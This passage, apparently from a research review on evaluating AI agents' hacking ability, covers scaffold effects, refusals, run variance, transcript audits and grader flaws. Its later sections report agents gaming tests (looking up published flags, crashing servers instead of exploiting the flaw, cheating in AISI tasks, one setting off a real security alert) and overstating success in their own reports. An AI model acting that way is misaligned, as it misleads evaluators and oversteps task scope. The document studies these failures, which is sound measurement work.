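The clearest case of a setup changing a model's score comes from outside security. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent plays unfamiliar games and has to work out the rules and the goal itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two scaffolds. In the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, the provider adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

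GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. Scores in the standard setup ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the tester requested, while all scores with the adapter were above 96%. The adapter also reduced the cost, from $26,000 to about $17,000 at the highest reasoning setting, presumably because the model did not have to keep rebuilding its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure.

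The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows the same pattern. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 100% in November 2026, but only with the adapter. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79% on the standard setup, which puts it about 9 points ahead of Astra. Comparing Claude's standard score with Astra's adapter score would instead put Claude 21 points behind.

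The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official setup, against 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI then ran its model with two API settings that retained its reasoning and condensed old text, and it scored 38.3%. ARC Prize's co-founder, François Chollet, accepted general settings that every customer can use, but ruled out scaffolds built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", which he considers acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

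Security agents also have to remember what they found hours earlier, so the same settings could affect their scores. The size of the effect may differ, though, because a security agent can usually save its findings in files outside the conversation.

### Refusals and filtered training data

A model can also fail because its developer doesn't want it to succeed. Kassianik and colleagues' two rounds of Cybench tests on the GPT-5.6 models, before and after user verification, show how much this can distort a ranking:

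| Model | Solved, before | Refused, before | Solved when not refusing, before | Solved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 of 117 runs | 87% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 of 117 runs | 99% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 of 117 runs | 100% | 87.2% |

The order within the family reversed completely. Counting refusals as failures had put Sol last, although it later did best. Excluding refusals would have given the later order, but the scores would have been too high. Sol's 100% comes from only 11 runs, and models may refuse some kinds of challenge more often than others. If a model refuses most of a test, neither method estimates its ability well.

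Scores also depend on how a test detects refusals. Kassianik and colleagues stopped a run at the first message that declined to continue, even though the model might have carried on after a reminder. Their program looked for apologies and similar phrases, and for signals from the provider's content filter. It could miss what the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) calls "soft refusals", in which gpt-oss-120b offered general advice on how to solve a challenge without taking the steps itself. The four models in that report solved between 17% and 27% of Cybench with ten tries per challenge, so even a few soft refusals could change their ranking.

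Switching off the safeguards, as AISI and CAISI have done, largely removes this problem, but most outside researchers can't do that. When they compare closed models with open-weight ones, their results may reflect refusal policies as much as ability. On Cybench, for example, DeepSeek v4 Flash refused none of its runs, while Claude Fable 5 refused all of them. Refusals make closed models look weaker than they are, and the lag of open models look shorter.

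Filtering the training data has a different effect, because the model never learns some of the material. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate. Its predecessor scored far lower, at 33%. If all the tasks were equally long, the logistic curve used earlier would make the drop equal to three to five months of progress at AISI's faster rate, depending on the steepness of the curve.

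Filtering the training data makes particular sense for an open-weight model, since anyone who runs the weights on their own computers avoids the filters on the developer's servers. But someone with suitable data could train some of the missing knowledge back in, so the filtered model's score isn't a firm limit on what it could do if misused. Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged four to five months behind Claude Mythos 5, but Moonshot had deliberately held it back, and an unfiltered version might have been closer to the frontier.

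### One scaffold for all models, or the best for each

Advocates of a common scaffold want to know which model does more with the same support. ARC Prize argues that a minimal interface favouring no provider makes comparisons consistent, and that a future general AI should be able to manage with it. A common scaffold is also cheaper to run and easier for others to check. It rules out differences in scores caused by the tester putting more work into one model's scaffold.

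But the same scaffold may not suit every model equally well. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% result was accurate for a setup that discarded the model's reasoning after each action, but it was a poor guide to what OpenAI's customers could get from the model.

Testers who look for the best scaffold for each model want to know how much a determined user could get out of it, which matters most for safety decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, given ordinary command-line tools, explored its own machine and gave up without looking for the targets. It found them when given a purpose-built toolkit called Incalmo, so a tester who had tried only the command-line tools would have badly underestimated the risk.

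Nobody can try every scaffold, and testers may put more effort into some models than others. A model tested with more scaffolds will tend to get a higher best score, even if only by chance. Suppose each score has a standard error of 4 points and all the scaffolds are equally good. The best of ten scores will exceed the true value by about 6 points on average, and the best of two by about 2. Testers can correct for this by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and measuring the score on another, and they should put similar effort into each model.

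For most purposes it seems best to report both kinds of result, as ARC Prize now does. *Cyber Model Arena*, a security test from the cloud-security company Wiz, similarly runs models both in a simple loop with a single command-line tool and in the coding agents made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If one model leads in both kinds of scaffold, the choice of scaffold hardly matters. If the models' order changes between scaffolds, a buyer should go by the scaffold they intend to use, and someone assessing the risk of misuse should go by each model's highest score.

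## What repeated runs show about reproducibility

An agent can succeed in one run and fail in the next, even when the model, scaffold, budget and target stay the same. Repeating a test shows how large this variation is, but it doesn't correct a mistake that affects many runs in the same way, such as a wrong setting. More runs then only make the wrong answer look more precise.

### 400 attacks on one server

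Erdem's study, with 100 runs for each of four models, is probably the most thorough repetition of a security test so far. The target was a practice server with a web shop, a remote login service and a file store, each with a known weakness. A run counted as a full success if the agent got into all three within 25 steps. Each of the 400 runs falls into one column:

| Model | Full success | Cut short by provider errors | Declared the job finished too early | Gave up within three steps | Ran out of steps |
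|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 0 | 52 | 20 | 3 |

Three of these models are small and Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, so the study provides little evidence of what current models can do and is more useful for understanding measurement. GPT-4o-mini ran out of steps in 23 runs, so a higher limit could have raised its score to as much as 79. Qwen usually stopped after getting into one or two services, so a reminder to check its work might have helped it more than extra steps.

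The ranking of the models also depends on which outcome the tester counts. Qwen came last on full successes but read the passwords kept in the file store most often, in 60% of its runs, compared with 2% for Gemini.

A difference in sampling temperature makes the models harder to compare. Erdem meant to use 0.3 throughout but left the setting out of the requests to Claude, which therefore ran at Anthropic's default of 1.0. Erdem argues that this makes Claude's behaviour look more varied without raising or lowering its success rate. The claim about success rate may be too optimistic. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one coding model's success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4% when they lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0, while a second model scored about 64% at both 0.2 and 0. These data don't show how Claude would have done at 0.3.

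Qwen tried passwords from the file store on the login service in 57% of runs and GPT-4o-mini did so in 49%, while Claude and Gemini never did. The order of attack seems to explain this better than the length of the conversation history, which Erdem suggests could be the cause. Qwen and GPT-4o-mini usually went to the file store first, while Claude and Gemini had already attacked the login service by the time they reached the file store. The scaffold trimmed the history of the three cloud models to roughly the last five exchanges, while Qwen, which ran locally, kept its full history. But GPT-4o-mini often reused passwords despite having the same short history as Claude and Gemini.

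The runs weren't fully independent either. One attack tool saved its results between runs, so 398 of the 400 runs started with a small part of the work already done. Erdem estimates that this saved 5 to 30 seconds per run and did not change the number of steps.

### An outage that looked like refusals

Anthropic's servers ran short of capacity during the seven hours of Claude's tests, and 91 of 1,135 requests returned an error. Erdem's software recorded each error as a refusal and ended the run if the error came after the first two steps. An early draft of the study therefore reported that Claude had refused in 42% of its runs, which readers could have taken as evidence that its safeguards stop many attacks.

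Erdem later checked the logs and found the same overload message behind all 91 events. The errors arrived in about half a second, while real replies took at least two seconds. In one run, Claude had already carried out four steps of the attack under the same instructions before the error occurred. Other customers reported the same fault at the time. Across all 400 runs, no model kept refusing after the software repeated that the test was authorised.

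The errors affected 42 runs. In 32 of them, errors made up at least 30% of the recorded stages, and Erdem puts these in a category of their own. Another 7 had fewer errors but also fell short of full success. The other 3 got into all three services despite the errors, so they count as successes. Claude's rank depends on what the tester does with these runs:

| Treatment of Claude's runs | Claude | Gemini |
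|---|---|---|
| Keep all 100 | 61 of 100 (61%) | 85% |
| Drop the 39 that errors cut short | 61 of 61 (100%) | 85% |
| Drop all 42 that had an error | 58 of 58 (100%) | 85% |

The 61% understates what Claude could do with a working connection, because it counts the runs lost to the outage as failures. Erdem publishes the figure and argues that the outage does not bias it, since the errors had nothing to do with Claude's behaviour. That would be right if the errors had removed runs from the sample at random. The hundred runs measured the model and the outage together fairly precisely, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 70%, far below the result of the unaffected runs.

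Dropping runs can also bias the results. The rule that removes 39 runs depends on the outcome, because it keeps runs that met an error and still succeeded. Suppose a model normally succeeds half the time and errors hit 40 of its 100 runs. If 10 of those recover and succeed while 30 fail, dropping the 30 leaves 40 successes in 70 runs, or 57%. Dropping every run with an error avoids this problem but removes too many long runs, because they make more requests. Struggling agents tend to have long runs. If 8% of requests failed at random, a 16-step run would have no errors 26% of the time, and a 25-step run only 12%. The real errors came in bursts, which weakens this effect.

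Neither bias seems large enough to explain Claude's perfect score. Suppose Claude really failed 15% of the time, as Gemini did, and its successes took 16 steps and its failures 25. Even with random errors at the 8% rate, the chance of 58 successes in 58 error-free runs would be about 1%. Claude would also have overtaken Gemini if 25 of its 39 lost runs had succeeded. So Claude probably would have led without the outage, at least on this server and at its higher temperature.

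Repeating the failed requests would have been better. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, normally reruns tests until no errors remain before it publishes a score. But when it compared companies that serve the same open-weight models, it allowed up to three retries and then scored errors as failures. Both policies make sense, because rerunning measures the model, while counting errors as failures measures the service a customer gets.

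### Average and best-of-three scores in ReproBench

*ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used fewer repeats on more targets. It gave five models three tries at each of 30 flaws in the built-in software of routers, cameras and similar devices, for a total of 450 runs. The agent gets only a CVE number, and has to find the device's software, get it running on an ordinary computer and trigger the flaw. A language model scores each run out of 100, mostly for the stages completed. In 45.3% of runs, the agent wrote its own program to imitate the flaw, which earned no credit for running or attacking the real software.

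The published averages are averages of each model's best score in three tries. He, Wu and colleagues don't give the plain average score, but their list of successful runs makes a similar comparison possible:

| Model | Average best-of-three score | Flaws triggered at least once, of 30 | Runs that triggered a flaw, of 90 | Runs with no log, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
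| MiMo-V2.5 | 52.9 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.0 | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7 | 1 | 3 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43.6 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Agents triggered the real flaw in 16 of 450 runs, or 3.6%. Each pairing of model and flaw was run three times, and 8 of the 150 pairings, or 5.3%, had at least one success. If every run had had the same independent chance of success, about 10% of pairings would have had at least one. The actual share was lower because the successes were concentrated in a few pairings. In three of the eight solved pairings, the model succeeded in all three runs.

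Best-of-three scoring also hides differences in reliability. GPT-5.5, Claude and DeepSeek each triggered one flaw, but GPT-5.5 did so in all three tries, Claude in two and DeepSeek in one. One flaw each is far too little evidence to rank the models.

The missing logs are a more serious problem. The main text attributes 15 failed runs to infrastructure, but an appendix reports that 81 runs failed for such reasons and left no log. GPT-5.5 lost 35 of its 90 runs this way, while MiMo lost only 3. If the lost runs scored close to zero, GPT-5.5 had fewer than two usable attempts per flaw on average, compared with almost three for MiMo. GPT-5.5's fourth place is therefore weak evidence about its skill. GLM-5.2's lead is more convincing because it came first despite losing 20 runs.

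One early decision could determine a run's outcome. In 14 of the 15 runs on one router flaw, the agent assumed that the device's software was unavailable and never tried to download it. In the remaining run, the agent tried and found the software on the manufacturer's site.

Coding tests can show a much larger difference between average and best scores. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), nine combinations of scaffold and model averaged 34.8 points, but 53.7 when only the best of three runs on each task counted. Depending on the combination, between 23% and 51% of tasks scored zero in some runs and above zero in others. Scores varied enough that a single run could reverse the order of the combinations.

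*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) shows why a few runs can be enough for someone using an agent but too few for someone testing it. Six combinations of scaffold and model each made 52 attempts to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Results typically varied more between identical runs of one combination than between the averages of the six combinations. When two combinations were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and ranking them reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. However, keeping the best of three attempts reliably gave a better program than a single attempt.

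The seven highest scores in that experiment all came from runs that had broken the rules, so anyone who keeps the best attempt should first check that it followed them.

### How large the noise is

Bjarnason and colleagues' coding scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points over ten runs, which is fairly typical. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports that two evaluations of the same model differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks, but by about 11 points on one with only 50 tasks.

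Newer models do not always score more consistently across runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), which has agents extend web applications over ten rounds of requests, repeated its full evaluation three times. The standard deviation of the overall grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 differed by only 0.001 in the main results, which is too little to rank them given this variation.

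Overall scores can hide much of the instability between runs, because tasks that change from pass to fail offset tasks that change from fail to pass. In *WatchPoint* (2026), the results of 113 of 980 web-development tasks (11.5%) changed between two runs of the same model at temperature 0. A second model's results changed on 12.7% of tasks.

But *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found almost none of this instability in function calling, where a model has to produce a correctly structured request to a piece of software. At temperature 0, results ever changed between runs on only 0.7% to 2.7% of tasks.

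The number of decisions in a task probably explains much of the difference. *Agentic Security* (2026) points out that if each of *L* decisions comes out the same way in two runs with probability at most κ, the runs match throughout with probability at most κᴸ. Agreement therefore compounds like success over a chain of steps. With κ at 99%, two runs match on all of 100 decisions at most 37% of the time. This fits the logs of Bjarnason and colleagues, where runs of the same agent usually diverged within the first few per cent of the text. The limit doesn't apply to how often scores match, because different routes can lead to the same outcome.

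*Agentic Security* says that two customers of an AI penetration-testing tool told its makers that repeat scans of unchanged code had reported different numbers of flaws. Wang and colleagues added a planning program to a hacking agent. In their stability test, Claude Code broke into about 75% of the targets in all three of its attempts. With the planner, the agent broke into every target all three times, and its costs varied much less. Taking some decisions away from the model seems to make results more repeatable.

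Cost often varies more between runs than success does. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) ran identical coding tasks ten times each, and the most expensive run typically read about 2.5 times as many tokens as the cheapest. If each model is run only once, a difference in cost per solve could easily be due to chance.

### Providers, model versions and machines

Repeating a test on one setup doesn't show what would happen on another, even with the same code and target. Epoch AI considers bugs and instability at the company serving a model the biggest source of evaluation errors, particularly for new models. It ran several open-weight models on a set of science questions through different companies, and each model's score depended on which company served it. Some services cut answers short or rejected requests when busy. One service never received the requested reasoning effort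 setting, so a model scored the same at all three levels.

How a tester connects to a model can matter even more. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service test between its own programming interface and the industry's standard one.

A developer can also change a hosted model without telling its customers. Both Erdem and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka warn of this, but neither study measured the effect, so its size is unknown. Using the same model name in each request helps only partly, because one name can cover different builds. For example, AISI's second result for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones came from a newer checkpoint. If AISI had not disclosed this, readers might have attributed the whole improvement to chance.

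Once a developer retires a closed model, outsiders can't repeat the test at all. Testers can avoid both problems by keeping a copy of an open-weight model and running it themselves.

The computer the agent works on also affects its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with six settings for memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than when the recommended amounts were strictly enforced.

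Under strict enforcement, the system killed a task's container, the sealed-off environment in which the agent works, as soon as it exceeded its resource allowance. This and other infrastructure faults ended 5.8% of tasks. Tripling the allowance cut that share to 2.1% but hardly changed the score, because most of the affected runs would have failed anyway. Raising it further let the agent solve tasks it otherwise couldn't, for instance by installing large software packages.

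The memory limit can change the gap between two models as well as their scores. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of tools, which uses up the memory if the limit is tight, while others write the mathematics from scratch. The effect is smaller on lighter work. On a set of 227 software bugs, giving models five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Memory limits may affect security agents that run heavy scanning or code-analysis tools more as they did on Terminal-Bench, but Anthropic did not test any such agents.

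Other researchers can't repeat tests on private tasks, such as AISI's ranges, however carefully the testers describe their settings. Tests on commercial practice platforms are also hard to repeat, though less so. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025), a review of 18 projects that used language models for hacking, notes that these platforms usually don't publish build instructions and may change the software on their machines. It recommends tests that other researchers can build offline, although these are more exposed to contamination.

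### How many runs, and what to record

Of the 18 projects that Happe and Cito reviewed, 14 stated how many times they ran each model. The number ranged from 1 to 10, with an average of 4.6 and a median of 5. Five runs can miss even a large difference between models. In Erdem's results, Gemini succeeded in 85% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%. With five runs each, models with these success rates would tie about 16% of the time, and the weaker model would score higher about 8% of the time. With one run each, they would tie more often than not.

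Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each model on each target, which is enough to detect a difference like 50% against 19%, but not one much smaller. For *Benchmarking LLMs for cybersecurity* (2026), the security-training company Hack The Box gave ten models ten attempts at each of ten web challenges, with a fresh copy of the target every time. That also makes 100 runs per model, but across ten targets instead of one, so the results are a better basis for a general ranking.

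NIST opened a consultation in January 2026 on draft guidance that covers AI agents as well as plain language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Researchers at Princeton responded with their own findings on agent reliability in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

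In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI measurement bodies, published best practices that mostly apply to agents but do not fully cover them. The network lists reliability, scaffold design and the configuration of the agent's environment as additional considerations, and refers testers to NIST's draft and a METR protocol.

Anthropic and Erdem, who ran into these problems themselves, give more specific advice. Anthropic wants testers to state the resources each task is guaranteed and the limit at which the system will stop it, and to spread runs over several days and times of day. Until testers do this, it advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points. Erdem asks for logs that separate provider errors from refusals and from failures of skill. The first study's logs did not do this at first, which led Erdem to mistake an overloaded server for a cautious model. The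 next study will also set the temperature explicitly for every provider.

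## What transcript audits reveal about recorded successes

Erdem found out about the overloaded server only by going back to the logs, and recorded successes need the same check. The scoring program in most challenge suites does not use the transcript, which is the full record of an agent's commands, the replies and any reasoning the model wrote down. An agent that happens to find the flag in a stray file therefore scores the same as one that breaks into the server.

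### Where a correct flag can come from

In a shortcut solve, the agent gets the flag without carrying out the intended attack. It may read a flag that the designers left exposed, recall it from training data, look it up in a published solution or guess it.

CAISI searched its old Cybench transcripts for cheating. All 14 models in one analysis had tried to guess a flag at least once, but none had guessed correctly. Models succeeded by looking up solutions online in four runs, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, put these runs at 0.3% of the Cybench total and call that figure a lower bound. CAISI also discovered that it had accidentally left one flag in a configuration file, where agents had found it.

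### How CTF-ABACUS audits a run

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* introduces a more thorough audit called CTF-ABACUS, which works as follows:

1. It rebuilds the run. The agents used the D-CIPHER scaffold, so the program merges the actions of the planner and its helpers into one sequence.
2. Two judge models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, separately label each action with a technique and a stage of the attack, such as gathering information or exploitation.
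3. The audit looks for the first action that really exploits the target. This takes judgement, because the auditors had no reference solutions.
4. It finds where the flag first appears, which can be in the target's output, in an outside source or only in the model's own reasoning.
5. It assigns an origin. A flag that came from the target after a real exploit is a genuine solve, while one that came from the target without an exploit counts as exposed. When a flag first appears in the model's reasoning, a human expert decides whether the model worked it out, remembered it or guessed it.
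6. Security researchers judged 92 of the cases again without seeing the program's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the exposed flags.

Those two percentages are consistent with 72 of 77 cases and 13 of 15. With only 15 checks of exposed flags, the 95% confidence interval for agreement in those checks runs from about 62% to 96%.

The researchers applied the audit to 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges, drawn from Cybench and three other suites. After they excluded 47 unusable runs, 1,056 of the remaining 1,388 had produced a correct flag:

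| Origin of the flag | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack visible in the transcript | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in the model's reasoning, as human experts confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed by the challenge | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered or looked up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Guessed, leaked or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Exposed flags were almost nine times as common as remembered and looked-up flags combined. But the audit can detect memorization only when a model recalls the flag itself. If a model remembers how to solve a challenge and carries out the steps, the run counts as a genuine solve, so the 17 cases are weak evidence about contamination in the wider sense that *CTFusion* tried to measure.

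Counting only attacks visible in the transcript lowers the six models' scores by 17.4% to 22.6%. These figures must be percentage points, because the 286 runs that lose credit are 20.6% of all usable runs but 27% of the successes. The strict count seems too harsh. In one reverse-engineering challenge, all six models worked out the flag by reasoning that human experts confirmed, and such reasoning may be the skill the challenge was meant to test. Crediting the 115 flags of this kind reduces the average drop to about 12 points.

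### Effects on the gap between models

The rank correlation between the models' original and verified scores was only 0.60. With six models, that could mean one model moved three places in the ranking and two others swapped. On the Hack The Box challenges the correlation was -0.06, so the original ranking did not predict the verified one.

The gaps between models changed much less. Every model lost between 17.4 and 22.6 points, so the audit can't have changed the gap between any two by more than about 5 points. A 10-point lead would have survived, but a 3-point lead might not have. The models probably changed rank because several had nearly the same score before the audit. Differences between models explained only 0.2% of the variation in the corrections, less than expected by chance, so there is no sign that some of the six rely on shortcuts much more than others.

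Differences between suites were larger. The share of correct flags for which the transcript showed an attack ranged from 62% on Cybench to 87%. The typical model also recovered only 36% of Cybench flags, whereas GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% in Kassianik and colleagues' test, which had a lower spending limit. A faulty setup may partly explain both results. In one Cybench run that the paper describes, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target, so it found the organisers' published solution and copied the flag. A model that can't reach the target can only succeed through a shortcut, so the high share of shortcuts may be due more to this installation than to Cybench itself.

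The audit has other weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.8 was both a judge and one of the models tested, and the main results use its labels, although the second judge's labels were similar. The $3 cap penalises models that need expensive runs. With about one attempt per challenge, some changes in rank could be due to chance.

Testers need to check individual runs as well as challenges, because removing faulty challenges would solve only part of the problem. Only five challenges exposed the flag to all six models. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, a third had both supported and unsupported solves, even when flags that models had worked out counted as supported.

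### Faulty grading and the checklist of 2025

A grader can also reward the wrong thing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) set out two conditions for a valid test in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Task validity means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the skill being tested. Outcome validity means the grader records a success if and only if the agent completed the task. They turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks, including Cybench. Seven fell short on task validity and seven on outcome validity.

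Some of the faults inflated scores. On one customer-service test, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, because the right response to an impossible request was to leave the records unchanged. Other faults made agents look less capable than they were. In the browser section of OSWorld, a test of computer use, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 problems and lowered one agent's score by 28 points.

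Zhu and colleagues then used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, the set of 40 vulnerable web applications. For one type of database attack, the grader had checked a log for traces of the attack but not whether it had worked. Agents now have to retrieve data from the database. Another type of attack required agents to make the web application contact a forbidden server, but the grader also gave credit if the agents contacted it themselves. The team noticed this fault because a fairly weak agent, based on GPT-4o, kept succeeding at a hard task.

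In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang report that the database fix affected nine tasks and lowered success rates by up to 32.5%, and that the server fix affected three tasks and lowered them by up to 10%. These figures can't be percentage points on the whole benchmark, because nine of its 40 tasks are only 22.5% of it. If they describe the affected tasks, the two fixes together would lower a total score by at most about 8 points. Zhu and colleagues also fixed smaller faults, including in two tasks that had counted a failed login as a success.

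Scores from different versions of the benchmark are not comparable. According to *CyberEvolver*, OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, on 34 tasks from the original version. Version 2.0 had been out for months by then. Version 2.1 later made another success condition stricter.

CAISI found similar loopholes in its own version of CVE-Bench, which includes private tasks. Some models crashed the target server by overloading it instead of using the specified flaw. Hamin and Edelman report that such successes made up at least 4.8% of all runs. Several models found the same loopholes, which were concentrated in a few tasks. CAISI has since changed its instructions to say that such an attempt counts as a failure.

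That rule makes sense for a test of whether an agent can exploit a particular flaw. But if a company wants to know whether an agent can take its website offline, a crash counts however the agent caused it. Whether a shortcut invalidates a success depends on what the test is meant to measure, which testers should decide before reading the transcripts.

### What agents claim and how far they get

Agents' own reports of success are even less reliable than faulty graders. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three scaffolds 20 targets with publicly known flaws and told each agent which flaw to use and what evidence to bring back, such as the contents of a particular file. Each scaffold tried each target three times with GPT-4.1 and three times with GPT-5.1, for 360 runs. The agents claimed success in 132 runs, but a manual audit found only 69 valid successes. In the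 invalid cases, agents had no real evidence, had guessed the answer or had obtained it in a way unrelated to the flaw.

How often agents mistook weak evidence for success depended heavily on the scaffold. With GPT-5.1, they did so in 89.6% of failed runs in EnIGMA, but in only 6.7% in PentestGPT, where a person carries out the commands that the model proposes. A ranking based on agents' own claims would favour systems that accept weak evidence.

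To measure partial progress, Yu and colleagues wrote a list of milestones for each target, such as confirming that the vulnerable page is reachable. An agent may reach a milestone by any valid route. Its progress in a run is

milestones reached / milestones on the list,

so a complete success scores 1. Repeated or irrelevant actions add nothing. The results show how much the gap between the two models depended on the scaffold:

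| Scaffold | Valid successes, GPT-4.1 | Valid successes, GPT-5.1 | Average progress, GPT-4.1 | Average progress, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 4 of 60 | 15 of 60 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| PentestAgent | 6 of 60 | 19 of 60 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| EnIGMA | 13 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

GPT-5.1 led by 18 points in PentestGPT and 22 in PentestAgent, but trailed by one run in EnIGMA. EnIGMA was designed for CTFs and has tools that are easy for a model to use, which may have helped the weaker model most. Its agents also tended to keep refining an attack on the wrong part of the target, and the stronger model did this almost as often as the weaker one.

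Average progress seems to show that GPT-5.1 got further in general, but most of the increase comes from its complete successes. If *A* is average progress and *S* is the success rate, then average progress in the failed runs is

*F* = (*A* − *S*) / (1 − *S*).

Progress in failed runs works out to 41% with GPT-4.1 and 42% with GPT-5.1 in PentestAgent, 29% with both models in EnIGMA, and 38% and 42%, respectively, in PentestGPT. Mythos Preview's failed runs on The Last Ones showed much the same pattern. GPT-5.1 may have failed on harder targets, though, so it could still be somewhat better even where progress in failed runs is equal.

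Most of the 291 failed runs stalled in the middle of the attack. The main obstacle was identifying the vulnerable part of the target in 39% of them and triggering the flaw in 35%. Only 6% stalled while finding the target and 4% while collecting the evidence. Deciding where a run stalled also takes judgement. Two auditors independently classified the stage of failure in a sample of 60 runs, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.73, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

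Newer models may fail at a later stage of an attack. For *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar read 54 failed runs by open models such as Kimi K3 and by Anthropic models up to Claude Opus 4.8. In 46 of them, the agent attacked the right flaw but couldn't complete the attack. The agent failed to discover the flaw in only one. One agent worked out the whole attack but failed because of a formatting error in a single character. Koyalwar works for ProjectDiscovery, which makes security tools, and the published summary doesn't include the underlying data. Still, both audits suggest that when agents fail, they usually know what kind of attack to try but can't carry it out on the specific target.

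*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov et al., 2026) also measured partial progress, testing ten models on ten vulnerable machines. In preliminary tests, no agent had taken full control of any machine, so the researchers divided each challenge into checkpoints based on a published solution. GPT-5.1 Codex Max completed 35% of the checkpoints on average, the next four models 20% to 22%, and the weakest 5%. The test excluded models above a set price, so a more expensive model might have scored higher.

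An agent graded by checkpoints may lose credit for taking a valid route missing from the published solution, although Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw no such case in the runs they graded by hand. On a different set of 54 web targets, Koyalwar found that half of all solves left the intended path and that 27% used a different but genuine exploit. Grading by the designer's route would have marked down agents for finding a flaw the designer had missed.

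### Breaking the rules of a test

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task's scope, whether or not the model intends to deceive. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it in some security tasks. CyberScoop names the models as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

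Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, or about 67. AISI used a language model to find the attempts and may have missed some. It found no clear tendency for more capable models to try to cheat more often, and suspects that the details of each model's training matter more.

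These rates count attempts, most of which may not have helped the model. AISI says that people review the transcripts behind all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated them. An attempt can still do harm outside the test. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model went so far in looking for another way to succeed that it set off a security alert at the institute, though AISI reports no damage.

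Koyalwar also saw agents leave the intended target most often when a task had no solution, and argues that they mistook the testing equipment for part of the challenge. That explanation fits the AISI case but can't account for all of AISI's results, because some models considered in their reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

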